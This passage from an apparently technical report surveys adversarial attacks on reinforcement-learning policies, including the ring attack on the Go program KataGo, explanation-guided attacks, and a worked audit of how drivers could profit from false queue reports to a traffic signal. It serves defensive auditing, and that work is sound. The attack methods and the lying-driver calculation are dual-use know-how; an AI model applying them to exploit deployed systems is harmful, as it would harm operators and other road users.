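People who don't use a policy may still affect it. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained bystander agents that take no part in the task and influence it only through the shared surroundings. In a simulated highway scenario with three controlled cars, three bystander vehicles reduced the success rate from 100% to 12%. In an intersection scenario, the success rate fell from 72% to 28%. In an eight-against-eight battle in the video game StarCraft II, neutral soldiers cut the trained side's win rate from 95% to 8%.

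The bystanders were adversaries rewarded for making the task fail or take longer. Their success shows how much influence an outsider can have, but not whether a self-interested outsider would use it. At a junction, a bystander might be a parked car that broadcasts its presence or a delivery van that stops where it blocks a detector. A shopkeeper who wanted traffic to pause outside the shop would have a motive to interfere, so the list of users in the second step should include people who never cross the junction.

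The repairs had problems similar to those seen with the humanoid runner. In one StarCraft task, retraining raised the win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered the win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. PATROL, a defence designed for games between two opponents, kept the win rate at 82% under attack in a small battle. The win rate fell to 38% after the attackers retrained and their number changed.

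### Tools for running these tests

*Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) describes an open-source program for testing learned policies. The program wraps a simulator's two basic operations, starting an episode and taking a step, and lets the tester add code before and after each one. That code can change the starting conditions, alter what the policy observes, check the outcome and record everything. The program works with games and control tasks for one or several agents.

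It supports several ways of testing for failures. A *search-based* test looks for starting conditions in which the policy fails. A *metamorphic* test checks how the result changes when the task changes in a known way. For instance, a policy that can balance a pole from a difficult angle should also manage from an easier one, but Gross and colleagues found more than 100 cases where it didn't. An *adversarial* test alters the policy's observations to make it choose a different action.

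None of these tests includes a user with something to gain. In the adversarial example, a car has to climb a hill, and the test uses the network's derivatives to find small changes to the network's inputs. Nobody benefits if the car fails. A tester could add a strategic driver through the same hooks, by replacing A's reported count before each step and recording every driver's wait afterwards. The tester would have to supply the driver's reward, costs and learning method. Gross and colleagues have not yet studied environments that depend on outside simulators, such as the driving simulator Carla, so a city would also need to check that the program works with its traffic model.

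Sometimes a very small search is enough to find a weakness, without training an opponent. In Connect Four, where players drop discs into seven columns and try to line up four, Gross and colleagues tried each possible opening move against a trained second player. The second player always won after four of the openings and lost after the other three. A first player who could continue the game as the trained first player did would only have to choose one of those three. Testers should try obvious variations like these before starting a larger search.

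### What a failed search shows

If a simulated user finds a way to gain 14 seconds, the policy's exploitability is at least 14 seconds. This is a *lower bound* because another user might gain more. Gleave et al. and Timbers et al. both describe their methods as giving lower bounds.

If the search finds no gain, the lower bound is zero. But anyone can choose to be honest and gain nothing, so exploitability was already known to be at least zero. A failed search proves nothing about the most a user could gain. It can still be good evidence that profitable behaviour is hard to find, provided that the search would probably have found such behaviour if it existed. Many searches fall short of this, as later or better ones show:

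| Search | What it found | What another method found |
|---|---|---|
| Learned exploiter against a poker policy that always calls (Timbers and colleagues) | A gain of 1.61 betting units per game | An exact gain of 2.33 |
| Hand-designed poker search against a random policy (Timbers and colleagues) | A gain of 5.69 units | An exact gain of 8.80 |
| False reports only at decisions that looked close (Saleh and colleagues) | An average wait of 5.2 seconds, against 5.3 with honest reports | 17.5 seconds when the attacker always exaggerated fully |
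| Always claiming to be two cars (Qu and colleagues) | A wait of 15.07 seconds, against 14.83 when honest | 10.37 seconds after training with the same limit |

The poker results come from a method called *approximate best response*. Timbers and colleagues freeze a policy and train an opponent against it that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. During the search, the opponent can query the frozen policy and infer its likely cards from its past actions. In small games, where the maximum possible gain can be calculated exactly, the method came close to it. For example, it found 93% of the possible gain against a learned policy for Leduc, a simplified form of poker. In the larger poker game in the table, it found 99% of the possible gain against a random policy but only 69% against one that always calls. The hand-designed search did much better against the policy that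 always calls, because its calculations assume exactly that behaviour. Neither method was best against every policy, which is a good reason to use more than one.

Ordinary competition is an even weaker test. In Leduc poker, a nearly perfect player won only about 30% of what a best response could have taken from the learned policy, because a player who aims to be safe against everyone doesn't concentrate on one opponent's mistakes. For the same reason, a traffic signal that works well with skilled, honest drivers may not work well with drivers who study how it behaves.

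A search may also fail because the user gets no useful feedback. In chess, the opponent trained by Timbers and colleagues learned to exploit a version of a policy saved early in training, but none of the later versions they tried. They suspect that the opponent never won a game against the later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Their method did beat a Go policy, and other researchers have since trained adversarial policies against KataGo, a much stronger Go program. A simulated driver could face the same difficulty. With three cars on A and nine on B, one driver on A must claim to be at least eight cars to go first. A driver that tries only smaller lies would see no benefit and might settle on honesty.

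Test results also depend on how much the simulated users know about the policy. The strongest exploiters in the Diplomacy experiments used the policy's own estimates of who was winning, and their success changed little as the policy trained for longer. Anthony and colleagues also tried exploiters without this inside knowledge, which relied on human games and estimates from a separately trained policy. These became less successful as training went on. Testing only with outsiders would therefore have made the policy look increasingly safe, although someone with inside knowledge could still beat it about as easily as before. An operator who expects a leak, or who plans to publish an explanation that attackers could search for weaknesses, should also test the policy against simulated users who have that extra knowledge.

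Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues (2025) report such a search carefully in *Beyond Reasoning*. They trained a policy for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, then trained exploiters against frozen versions of it for a million steps each. Exploiters earned about 1.0 units per round against an early version and about 0.25 against later ones. For comparison, winning every round with a successful bid would earn 2. Exploiters with much larger networks did no better, so network size probably wasn't limiting them. The researchers still call the result a lower bound, because a better exploiter might exist. In the two-player game, exploiters won 56% of 1,000 hands, while expert human players won 52% of 100. The experts played too few hands to rule out having no advantage, so relying on their result would have missed a small but real weakness.

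To make a failed search more informative, an auditor should first try simple rules such as "always report ten", which take little effort to test and sometimes beat complicated methods. The auditor can then check the search on a controller with a known weakness. If simulated drivers can't learn to exploit a signal that openly gives green to the longer reported queue, their failure against the real controller is weak evidence that it can't be exploited. The auditor can also repeat the training from different starting points and record how much practice the successful drivers needed. Timbers and colleagues argue that this effort is itself informative, because a policy that only one obscure strategy can beat is better than a policy that anyone can beat.

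The auditor can also find a gain that isn't real. If the auditor trains 20 drivers and picks the one with the shortest wait, that driver may just have met light traffic. The auditor should test the chosen driver in new traffic before reporting the gain. The new measurement still has a margin of error, so it supports a lower bound above zero only if the gain is clearly larger than that margin.

When the problem is small enough, exact calculation is better than a search. For example, the signal that receives only two counts has 121 possible inputs. If one driver can claim to be anything from one to ten cars, an engineer can check all 1,210 combinations and find the largest gain from a single decision. For Leduc poker, an exact calculation took 30 millionths of a second, while the learned approximation took 150 seconds. But a whole trip through a city involves many decisions, each of which changes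 the traffic at the next junction, so an exact answer is usually impractical to compute.

The written result should therefore state the limits of the search, as in "drivers who saw only their own approach, could claim to be up to three cars and practised for 3,000 simulated runs gained less than one second per trip". An engineer could defend that statement, but not the much broader claim that "the signal is not exploitable". Readers can then see which changes would call for a new test, such as a higher limit on reported cars or drivers who know more about the policy.

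## A Go program whose own forecasts missed its weakness

KataGo is a free program that plays the board game Go far better than any human. It estimates its own chance of winning at every move, so anyone can compare its forecasts with what happened. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, and it won almost every game. For most of a typical game against this opponent, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%.

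### What a 99% forecast means

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and the opponent captures the whole group by filling them all.

For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible next move and estimates the chance of winning. A *tree search* then tries sequences of moves, uses the network to evaluate the position at the end of each one, and chooses a move based on the results. The number of *visits* measures how much searching the program does. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already stronger than any human with 128 visits a move. But if the search stops before a group is captured, the choice of move still depends on the network's estimate of whether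 the group is safe.

KataGo learned by playing against itself, and its win estimate was fitted to the results of those games. A 99% forecast therefore describes how similar positions usually end when both sides play like KataGo. Rare errors barely affect the forecast's accuracy when it is averaged over such games. Suppose KataGo always loses from one in every 1,000 positions with a 99% forecast, and the forecast is right for the other 999. KataGo would still win 98.9% of the time overall, and a check against ordinary games would almost certainly miss the problem.

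### Two ways to beat KataGo

Wang and colleagues froze KataGo's policy and trained a new network to beat it, much as an auditor would train simulated drivers against a frozen traffic-signal policy. The attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the weights. Its tree search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attacker began with random weights and played early, weak versions of KataGo, then moved on to stronger ones as it started to win.

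The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and this attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early. KataGo had surrounded most of the board but left some enemy stones inside its territory, and under the scoring rules used for computer Go, that territory didn't count. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move in each game, KataGo's forecast of its own chance of winning was above 99.5%. The attacker's network estimated the attacker's chance of winning the same games at 98.6%, close to the true 98.8%, so a network could judge these positions correctly.

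The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result was still open. The attacker lost all 1,600 games against this patched version, which confirmed that early passing had caused the defeats.

They trained a second attacker against the patched program, using about 14% of the computing that had gone into training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, put the share at 10% because they estimate that training KataGo took more computing. The second attacker won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the patched program at 4,096 visits a move. Against the unpatched program at ten million visits, which can take over an hour a move, it won 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

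This attacker builds a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's surrounding stones form a ring, known as a *cyclic group*. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. In one game that an expert analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time before move 189. The expert thought a player with only a few months' experience might have found the move.

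The attacker is otherwise a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about beginner level. It beats KataGo only by exploiting a specific weakness.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against a strong KataGo-based program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. In an online thread, *Potential rank inflation on OGS or How To Beat KataGo*, one player posted a few diagrams of the trap and another reported using it to beat a KataGo program. That program searched only 50 positions a move, which made it a much easier opponent than Pelrine's.

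### What the researchers found inside the network

KataGo's forecast often collapsed just one move before it lost the ring. In some games the forecast swung wildly first. The attacker's forecasts changed more gradually and were less confident. Someone watching only KataGo's forecast would usually have had no warning while the ring could still be saved.

More search helped KataGo in some positions but not others. The researchers tested ten positions in which KataGo had made a losing move against an earlier version of the attacker. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the fully trained attacker at a million visits. Even with a billion visits, it chose a losing move in all five. The stronger attacker tended to make its decisive move longer before the capture, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the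 threat.

To find out where the error arose, the researchers made pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two. One position in each pair contained a complete ring and the other a broken one, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same. KataGo's network often judged the two positions very differently. Inside the network, two or three of the 256 channels in layer 26 (each a grid with one number for every point on the board) differed across the whole board. This difference disappeared when the researchers compared two positions in which the ring was already broken.

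The same channels also changed when KataGo's developers retrained it on ring positions, which is good evidence that the channels are connected with the weakness. But the retrained network already differed from the original in earlier layers, and Wang and colleagues say the channels may not be the root cause. A stronger test would copy the channels' values from the broken-ring position into the complete-ring one. If the forecast then became accurate, the channels would be carrying the error.

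The researchers already knew which positions to compare when they did this analysis, because the attacker had exposed them. They write that they had not known of the weakness before they trained the attacker. The network has roughly 10,000 channels (about 40 layers of 256), and someone inspecting them beforehand would have had no particular reason to compare rings with broken rings. Even a channel that clearly responded to rings might not have looked suspicious, since a good player should notice them too. The analysis therefore shows that researchers can find traces of a known exploit inside a network, but it is not evidence that they would have found the exploit by looking there first.

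### A known misjudgement that nobody had exploited

In a post that luigi quotes in *Ars Technica article about go*, KataGo's creator, David Wu, recalls testing other Go networks "a couple years ago" and finding that they had great trouble with cyclic groups. He did this by giving them positions to judge, and didn't need to understand their internal workings.

To predict the exploit, someone would also have had to know that an opponent could lead KataGo into such a position from an empty board, and that the resulting capture would be large enough to win the game. Rings are rare in ordinary play, so treating the misjudgement as a minor fault would have been reasonable. The attacker showed that an opponent could exploit it consistently, which nobody had known, according to Wang and colleagues.

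Wu also offers a theory of why the network misjudges rings in the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*. Each step of KataGo's network mainly passes information between neighbouring points. To count a group's liberties, each stone could add its own liberties to the total arriving from one side and pass the sum on to the next stone. In a line of 20 stones with five liberties between them, the totals arriving at a stone from both sides, plus its own liberties, correctly add up to five.

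If the ends of the line join to form a ring, the messages keep circulating. After 40 steps, each has gone round twice and its count has reached ten liberties. A stone with no liberties of its own would receive a count of ten from each direction, for a total of 20. The network would then treat a group close to capture as very safe.

Wu found that the misjudgement usually disappeared when he edited a position to break the ring but kept the inner group surrounded. Three other Go programs he tested also badly misjudged rings. These results support the idea that rings cause the problem, but do not show that the network counts liberties twice. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, but acknowledged having no direct evidence for the counting method. Haoxing Du, who had studied the internal workings of another Go network, thought it was "likely not that hard" to get a rough idea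 of why the attack works, but had not looked into it.

### Retraining KataGo and attacking it again

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from ring positions, many of which he had prepared by hand. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the retrained program when the program used a moderate amount of search.

Wu had already warned that this might not be enough. Posting as lightvector in *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, he wrote that the network had improved mostly in positions close to the final capture, and was probably "still quite exploitable" by someone who set the trap earlier. Wang and colleagues later trained their attacker further, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. Wu had predicted correctly from the network's behaviour, although he already knew which weakness to look for.

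Tseng and colleagues tested three defences. The first was the continued retraining on selected ring positions. For the second, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a *transformer*, a type of network that can directly combine information from distant parts of the board. The table gives the results of the main ring attacks. The attacker's share includes the training of any earlier attacker it was built from.

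| Program under attack | Attacker's share of the program's training compute | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo before retraining, 2022 | 10% | 97% at 4,096 visits |
| Retrained on ring positions, December 2023 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 |
| Retrained further, May 2024 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
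| New program using a transformer | 467% | 78% at 65,536 visits |

The retrained programs resisted the attacks they had trained against but lost to new variations. The program retrained for nine rounds also lost 66% of its games to the original KataGo, so the defence made it worse at ordinary Go. In *Beyond the board*, a discussion of these results, Wu points out that ring positions vary widely in the size of the ring, the groups inside it and the number of liberties. Learning some of these positions seems to help too little with the rest.

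The transformer result also tests whether the weakness comes only from passing information between neighbours. If it did, a transformer should not have it. The original attacker, which had never played the transformer program, still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits, and a version of the attacker trained against the transformer program did far better. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the older type of network does not cause the weakness. They suspect self-play, since a program that plays only itself may never explore such positions. However, KataGo could still be double-counting liberties while the transformer misjudges rings for another reason. The 467% in the table looks high mainly because the transformer program had little training. Adapting the existing attacker took less computing than training the transformer program.

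Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that doesn't use rings. It won 91% of games against the December 2023 program at 512 visits, and was trained with 6% of the compute used to train that program. KataGo gives up two stones for no good reason and then needs to capture one back, but can't because the *superko* rule forbids repeating an earlier board position. A sample game on the website *Adversarial policies in Go* looks typical for more than 100 moves before this happens.

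Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed the superko rule, even though one of its inputs marks moves the rule forbids. Someone reading a list of its inputs could easily have concluded, wrongly, that it took the rule into account. Anyone could have run Wu's test before the attack, but they would have needed to choose one of the rare positions where the rule makes a difference.

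### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer networks may reduce the weakness. In 2025, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* described ResTNet, which combines transformer layers with the older kind. Tseng and colleagues report that an earlier paper found this type of mixed network more resistant to ring positions than a similar conventional one, but still vulnerable. KataGo gained a transformer network in mid-2026. *Transformers are here*, an announcement by the Go analysis service AI Sensei, reports that it misreads complicated fights less often, but doesn't report any test against ring attacks.

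강 (2026), in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*, reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, won a three-game match against KataGo in July 2026 after losing the first game. Shin had a two-stone head start and seems to have won by ordinary strong play, so the match provides little evidence about rings.

In August, the champion Ke Jie said that people can beat the best Go programs by pretending to play badly, even after giving them nine stones, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). He suggested that the programs don't understand what such an opponent is doing. Wang and colleagues had already tested a simple version of this. Opponents that played at random, stayed near the edge or copied KataGo's moves almost never beat the patched program, even when it used no search. Strange play is therefore not enough, and an attacker must also create the right kind of position.

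Researchers have made more progress in explaining chess networks. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) extracts readable features from the chess program Leela Chess Zero, traces how they lead to a decision in a case study, and checks the account by intervening on those features. No comparable account of KataGo's ring weakness seems to have appeared. Such an account could settle whether the network counts liberties twice. But to show that these methods can predict exploits, researchers would first have to identify a weakness in a new network, then test whether an opponent could exploit it.

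### What the Go results mean for a traffic signal

A win forecast gives the likely result but not the reasons for it, so its failure in KataGo doesn't prove that a saliency map or a surrogate would have failed too. But some explanations use the same kind of estimate, including Shefin and colleagues' graphs and McCalmon and colleagues' method for marking critical states. If KataGo's forecast is still 99% after a losing move, no other move can appear more than one percentage point better. An explanation based on those forecasts would rate the choice as unimportant, even though it decided the game.

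The win rates don't carry over to strategic users. An adversary playing KataGo gains from any serious misjudgement the program makes. It can also give up most of the board for one large capture, because losing narrowly is no better than losing heavily. A driver, however, loses time whenever a trick fails. If a trick adds 20 seconds to each of nine trips and saves 100 seconds on the tenth, the driver loses 80 seconds overall and has no reason to use it.

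Even so, self-interested users could create situations that were rare in a controller's training, as the Go attacker did. The attacker made only legal moves, and KataGo received the correct board position. Checking radio reports against road detectors would therefore not stop a similar attack on a traffic controller, such as drivers bunching together to change when the lights turn green. Drivers could also learn the trick from others, as Go players learned the ring attack from diagrams and recorded games.

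An engineer can look for this kind of failure by comparing the controller's estimates with what happens. If a traffic signal's estimates of future delay are accurate in honest traffic but much too low once simulated drivers have learned to shorten their waits, the drivers have found states that the controller misjudges. An installed signal could make this comparison every few minutes, whereas KataGo's forecasts can be checked only when the game ends. The check would still miss exploits that leave total delay unchanged, such as a false report that breaks a tie.

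## Searching an explanation for exploitable patterns

KataGo's developers could have tested how it judged rings long before an attacker used them, but they had no particular reason to look there. An explanation can give an engineer such a reason, because it names things the policy responds to, and users may control some of them. The following *pattern audit* uses an explanation to draw up a list of possible exploits and then tests them:

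1. List the inputs that each rule or decisive moment depends on.
2. Note who controls each input and what it costs them to change it.
3. Find the cheapest change that alters the action.
4. Estimate what the user gains over the whole episode, such as a trip or a game.
5. Confirm the gain in simulation.
6. Repair the policy and repeat the audit.

### The audit on the traffic rule

One example is the rule "the longer reported queue goes first", with three cars on A, five on B, 30 seconds for each green and ties going to B. The table covers the first two steps from the point of view of a driver on A.

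| Input | Who controls it | Cost to a driver on A |
|---|---|---|
| Reported cars on A | Drivers on A | Almost nothing, plus the risk of a penalty |
| Reported cars on B | Drivers on B | Needs an accomplice or a false location |
| Which approach wins a tie | The operator | Out of reach |
| Time of the next decision | The signal | Nothing to observe it, some delay to arrive at a better moment |

The easiest change is again for one driver on A to claim to be four cars. This saves the driver 30 seconds at this junction, but the driver may lose that time later in the trip. Suppose the trip passes ten junctions, and at three of them the driver's approach has one or two fewer cars than the other. If the system accepts claims of up to four cars, a false report adds at most three and changes the lights only at those three junctions. The savings at the three junctions add up to 90 seconds, but after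 two of them the driver reaches the next red light 30 seconds sooner and waits there instead, so the trip is only 30 seconds shorter.

The driver also risks a penalty. At the earlier odds (a one in 500 chance of losing an hour), the expected penalty is 7.2 seconds per false report, or 72 seconds for lying at all ten junctions, which is more than the driver gains. Lying only where it changes the lights reduces the expected penalty to about 22 seconds and leaves a net gain of about eight seconds. A driver who understands the rule can therefore save time by lying, even though lying everywhere would lose time.

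In the fifth step, the engineer can test the suspected exploit in the simulator as before, then let simulated drivers start from it and search for a better version.

If the gain is real, the city might repair the signal by counting cars with detectors in the road. Detectors count real vehicles, so the first row of the audit is then different. The easiest change is now for three more cars to join A. One driver would struggle to arrange that, but a delivery firm that sends its vans out together could do it.

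### Searching for the cheapest change

For policies with discrete states, the search method STACHE can carry out the third step exactly. Elashkin and Grumberg describe each state by a set of factors and define the distance between two states as

d(s, s′) = Σ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ| + (number of categories that differ)

The sum covers numerical factors, such as counts. Categories, such as colours, either match or don't. The search moves outwards one unit at a time until the action changes. The *robustness region* is the set of connected states where the action stays the same.

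They tried this on Taxi, a grid game in which the agent collects and delivers a passenger. When the taxi was at the passenger's location, a fully trained agent picked up the passenger, and the region contained only three states, which differed in the passenger's destination. In another state, the agent drove south, and the region contained 125 states. A half-trained agent in that state drove north, away from the passenger, and every one-unit change to the state altered its action. A small region can therefore mean either that the action is right in only a few states or that the agent's decision is unreliable.

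At the two-approach signal, B goes first in 66 of the 121 possible states (each count ranges from zero to ten). With three cars on A and five on B, the four nearest states where A goes first are each three units away: six cars on A and five on B, five and four, four and three, or three and two. These changes are equally small by this distance, but a driver on A who can only add cars to A's count can reach only the first state.

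For an audit, the distance should therefore use the user's costs:

c(s, s′) = Σ cⱼ |xⱼ − x′ⱼ|

Here cⱼ is the effort this user needs to change input j by one unit, and it is infinite if the user cannot change that input. The search then has to expand states in order of the total effort needed to reach them, instead of their distance. The engineer may also need a separate list of these values for each kind of user, since a driver on B controls a different count.

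### Mirroring a rule to expose weak decisions

*ORCAID* describes a way to look for weak decisions without first guessing what they are. Each of ORCAID's if-then rules contains a simple formula for the action. In Mountain Car, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, two rules performed as well as the original network.

The researchers then mirror a rule, for example turning a rule for a pole leaning left into one for a pole leaning right. They run the task again, using the mirrored rule instead of the policy wherever the rule applies. If the total reward rises, the policy was making poor decisions in those situations.

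The experiment covered 50 random mirrorings under each of four strategies. With ORCAID's rules, 38% of attempts improved the policy for a double pendulum balanced on a cart, by up to 5.0%. For Half Cheetah, a simulated running robot, 14% of attempts with these rules improved the policy, by up to 2.9%. Rules from an ordinary decision tree improved the Half Cheetah policy more often, in 19% of attempts, but by at most 2.6%.

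An engineer could use the same test on a traffic signal by swapping roads A and B. Suppose the signal gives B the green when B has five cars and A has four, and also when B has four and A has five. If nothing about the roads justifies this, giving A the green in the second case would reduce delay. The engineer would also learn that drivers on B can get the green with a smaller false report than drivers on A.

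However, a signal that acts on false reports equally on both approaches would pass the mirroring test. The test shows where the operator could do better, which isn't always where a user could gain.

### Finding decisive moments

When a policy has no short set of rules, the audit can start from the moments that matter most to the result. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, find these moments from recordings alone, without access to the policy's network. Their model has three parts. A neural network summarises the state and action at each time-step. A statistical model called a Gaussian process then relates similar steps and similar episodes to each other. Finally, a weighted sum over the time-steps predicts the final reward:

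y = Σ wₜ fₜ + noise

Here fₜ is the model's summary of step t, and the weight wₜ shows how important that step is. The basic model uses the same weights for every episode, so it works best in games that unfold similarly each time.

To measure fidelity, Guo and colleagues take the longest unbroken run of steps among those the explanation ranks highest. They replay the episode up to that run, force the agent to act at random during it, and let the agent finish normally. The score is

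log(l / T) − log(|d| / d_max)

where l is the length of the run, T the length of the episode, d the change in reward and d_max the largest possible change. A low score is good. If random actions in 10 of 200 steps change the reward by half the maximum, the score is log(0.05) − log(0.5), or about −2.3.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network to decide when the agent can safely act at random. This mask network sees the current state and either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random one. Its training minimises

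|η(masked agent) − η(original agent)|

where η is the expected total reward. A further condition requires the mask to randomise at least a set share of the steps, since otherwise it could simply leave every action alone. The steps it leaves alone are the decisive ones. In Pong, these were the moments when the ball was approaching the agent's paddle. Across ten games, the masked agent's reward differed from the original's by 5.2% on average and 15.0% at most.

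Both methods rank moments by their effect on the policy's own reward. At a junction, this would highlight decisions that greatly affect total delay, but it could miss a near-tie that one driver would benefit from tipping. An engineer could instead train a mask to preserve a driver's waiting time. The decisions the mask left unchanged would then be the ones that most affect that driver's wait.

### Whether more faithful explanations guide attacks better

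In their 2025 survey, Cheng and colleagues conclude that attacks work better when guided by more faithful explanations, so better explanations can make a policy more vulnerable. They cite EDGE and StateMask as evidence. Cheng and both coauthors also worked on StateMask, and one of the three worked on EDGE.

Guo and colleagues explained 2,000 games that the agent had won, picked the 30 time-steps most often identified as decisive, and forced random actions at those steps in 500 new games. In Pong, the agent's win rate fell by 65 percentage points when EDGE chose the steps and by 20 to 30 points when four other methods did. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, the runner-and-blocker game, the drops ranged from 29 to 35 points across methods, with standard deviations of up to 6. In a penalty shoot-out, the win rate fell by 43 points with EDGE and 41 with the next best method. EDGE had the highest fidelity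 in all three games, but its attack was clearly better than every other method's only in Pong.

The StateMask experiments forced random actions in 10% of the steps across 500 games. The table shows how many percentage points the agent's win rate fell. Value-max selects the states the agent rates highest, and LazyMDP selects those where the best action is much better than the average one.

| Game | EDGE | Value-max | LazyMDP | StateMask |
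|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 63.0 | 0.4 | 36.2 | 84.9 |
| You-Shall-Not-Pass | 2.6 | 14.8 | 28.9 | 35.9 |
| Connect Four | 33.3 | 26.3 | 22.6 | 35.4 |
| DouDizhu, a card game | 0.3 | 18.6 | 25.2 | 29.9 |
| StarCraft II | 70.0 | 77.3 | 72.0 | 83.0 |

StateMask had the highest fidelity and the most damaging attack in every game, which fits the survey's claim. But its lead in Connect Four was smaller than the variation between runs. EDGE's result in You-Shall-Not-Pass was 35.1 points in its own paper but 2.6 here. The two experiments differed in how many steps they attacked, and possibly in other ways, so how much an explanation helps an attacker seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

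The claim is also partly true by definition. The fidelity test measures how much the reward changes when someone forces random actions at the chosen steps, and the attack does nearly the same thing. Guo and colleagues point out that their attack applies the explanation to new games, while the fidelity test replays the games already explained. The attack therefore tests whether the explanation generalises, but not whether someone who cannot control the agent could use it.

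*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing that. It presents ARCS, which trains an opponent that can also see what its victim sees but affects the victim only through ordinary moves. A language model writes the opponent's reward function and revises it based on the training results. A separate network identifies critical states, where a random action by the victim would do the most harm. The opponent then trains further, with an extra reward for influencing the victim in those states.

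The first check forced random actions at the critical states in three contests between simulated robots and three motorway driving tasks. This raised the victim's failure rate by 23 to 35 percentage points. Forcing the same number of random actions at randomly chosen states raised it by only 3 to 6 points, so the method does find states that affect the outcome.

Opponents limited to ordinary moves benefited much less. Jiang and colleagues gave the extra training to three kinds of opponent in each of the six tasks. Success rates rose in all 18 cases, by 3 to 8 percentage points and about 5 on average. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, for example, forced random actions raised the victim's failure rate from 52% to 79%, while the extra training raised the best opponent's success rate from 80% to 85%. Some of the gain may come from training for longer, because each opponent was compared with itself before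 the extra training.

The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the survey's. Knowing when a policy is vulnerable greatly helps someone who can override its actions, but seems to give only modest help to someone who has to provoke the mistake. None of the experiments measured what a self-interested user would gain. A driver who knows which light change matters most still has to find a report or an arrival time that causes it.

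### Estimating the gain over several steps

The fourth step of the audit requires an estimate of what follows a decisive moment. Saulières, Cooper and Bannay (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Explained via Reinforcement Learning*, explain a policy by showing the best, worst and most likely futures over a few steps from one state. Finding the exact best and worst futures quickly becomes too slow as the number of steps grows, so they approximate these futures by training the environment as a second agent. For the worst future, this agent's reward is roughly the opposite of the policy's.

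In their first task, Frozen Lake, an agent crosses slippery ice with holes in it. It moves in the intended direction a third of the time and otherwise slides to one side. The hostile agent chooses the direction of the slide. To check each worst case, the researchers generated 10,000 random futures from the same state and calculated the share that turned out no worse for the agent than that case. On a small map, this share was 100% for all seven starting states. On a larger map, it averaged 83% over 20 states, and the low values came from parts of the map that the agent had rarely visited during training. In a task with four drones in wind, it averaged 94% over 30 starting positions.

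Even a score of 100% doesn't guarantee how the worst case will turn out. Five slips on the ice can happen in only 243 ways, so 10,000 random futures will cover nearly all of them. But if the wind pushes each of the four drones separately in one of four directions, six steps allow up to about 280 trillion combinations, and the sample could easily miss a rare disaster.

The hostile agent learned nothing on a map where the policy could avoid every hole. Saulières and colleagues call this strong evidence that the policy is good. The evidence is convincing on a small map they designed to be safe, but in a larger task an agent might also learn nothing because it never happened to succeed.

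For a pattern audit, the second agent should control only what a user controls and have the same reward as that user. At the junction, it would choose one driver's reports and try to shorten that driver's wait. Comparing the resulting future with the most likely honest one would give an estimate of the driver's gain. Saulières and colleagues looked only five or six steps ahead, too few to show whether a driver who saves 30 seconds at one light loses them at the next. They also warn that their explanations are less reliable in states the policy rarely visits.

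### Repairing what the audit finds

Guo and colleagues repaired their agents by replaying lost games. They tried random actions at the five most important consecutive steps, ten times per game, and saved any that turned the loss into a win. The repaired agent uses the saved action whenever it reaches nearly the same state. This raised win rates by 1.2 to 2.9 points. When other explanation methods chose the steps, some repairs made the agent worse, by up to 3.7 points in Pong.

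The StateMask experiments instead restarted training from the decisive moments. Win rates rose by 0.5 to 2.4 points in the four games with published results in the main comparison. The explanation method that is more useful for an attack isn't always more useful for repair. In Pong, EDGE led to a more damaging attack than LazyMDP (63 points compared with 36) but a smaller improvement after repair (1.1 compared with 1.5).

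According to the 2025 survey, training only from decisive moments can easily make the agent too specialised. *RICE* (2024) addresses this by mixing decisive moments with the task's ordinary starting states. Its explanations had about the same fidelity as StateMask's, but the agents it repaired improved more. The success of a repair therefore depends on the choice of training situations as well as on the accuracy of the explanation.

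Guo and colleagues got a larger improvement by hiding the blocker from the runner that loses to a blocker lying on the ground. When they hid it at the moments EDGE had marked as decisive in lost games, the runner's win rate rose by 35 percentage points, compared with 9 to 25 when they used other methods to choose the moments. But Gleave and colleagues had found that hiding a normal blocker throughout the game made the runner lose more often, so a repair like this also needs testing against ordinary opponents.

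### Whether people find flaws with explanations

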